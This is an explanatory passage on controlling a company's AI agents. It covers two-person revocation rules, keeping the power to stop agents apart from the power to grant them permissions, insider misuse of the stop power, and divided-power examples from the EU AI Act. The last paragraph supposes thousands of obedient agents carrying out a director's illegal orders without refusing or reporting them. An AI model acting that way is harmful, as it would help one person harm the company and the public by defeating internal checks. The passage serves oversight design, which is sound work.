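Letting either of two people in each department revoke an agent's permissions looks best for everyday use. A company also needs a way to stop all its agents, for example if an attack spreads between departments. It could give this power to a small central team and require two members to agree, since a mistaken company-wide stop does more harm than a mistaken stop in one department. Each department could still stop its own agents immediately.

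The damage from a stolen account depends even more on whether it can also grant permissions. A thief who can only stop agents can cause an expensive interruption, but one who can grant permissions can send the company's money elsewhere. This is another reason to keep the power to stop agents separate from the power to authorise them.

Insiders can misuse a stop power too. For example, a manager could stop the agent that audits his expenses. The stop should still take effect at once, but the system should immediately notify someone outside his department who can restart the agent.

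The AI Act contains two examples of divided power. For biometric identification, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. Either person can prevent action by refusing to confirm. The Act also empowers the Commission to adopt certain detailed rules, and either the European Parliament or the Council can revoke that power at any time without the other's agreement. The revocation takes effect the day after its publication or on a later date, and rules already in force remain valid. This arrangement shows that two bodies can share the power to revoke without either being able to block the other, though a day's delay would be far too long for a purchasing agent.

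Concentrated power to give agents orders is probably more worrying than concentrated power to stop them. If a director asks human staff to do something illegal, some of them may refuse or report it, but thousands of obedient agents might do neither. Giving the power to stop the agents to someone who doesn't answer to the director restores part of that check. For example, an internal auditor who reports to the company's board could hold it, with no power to instruct the agents or give them new permissions.
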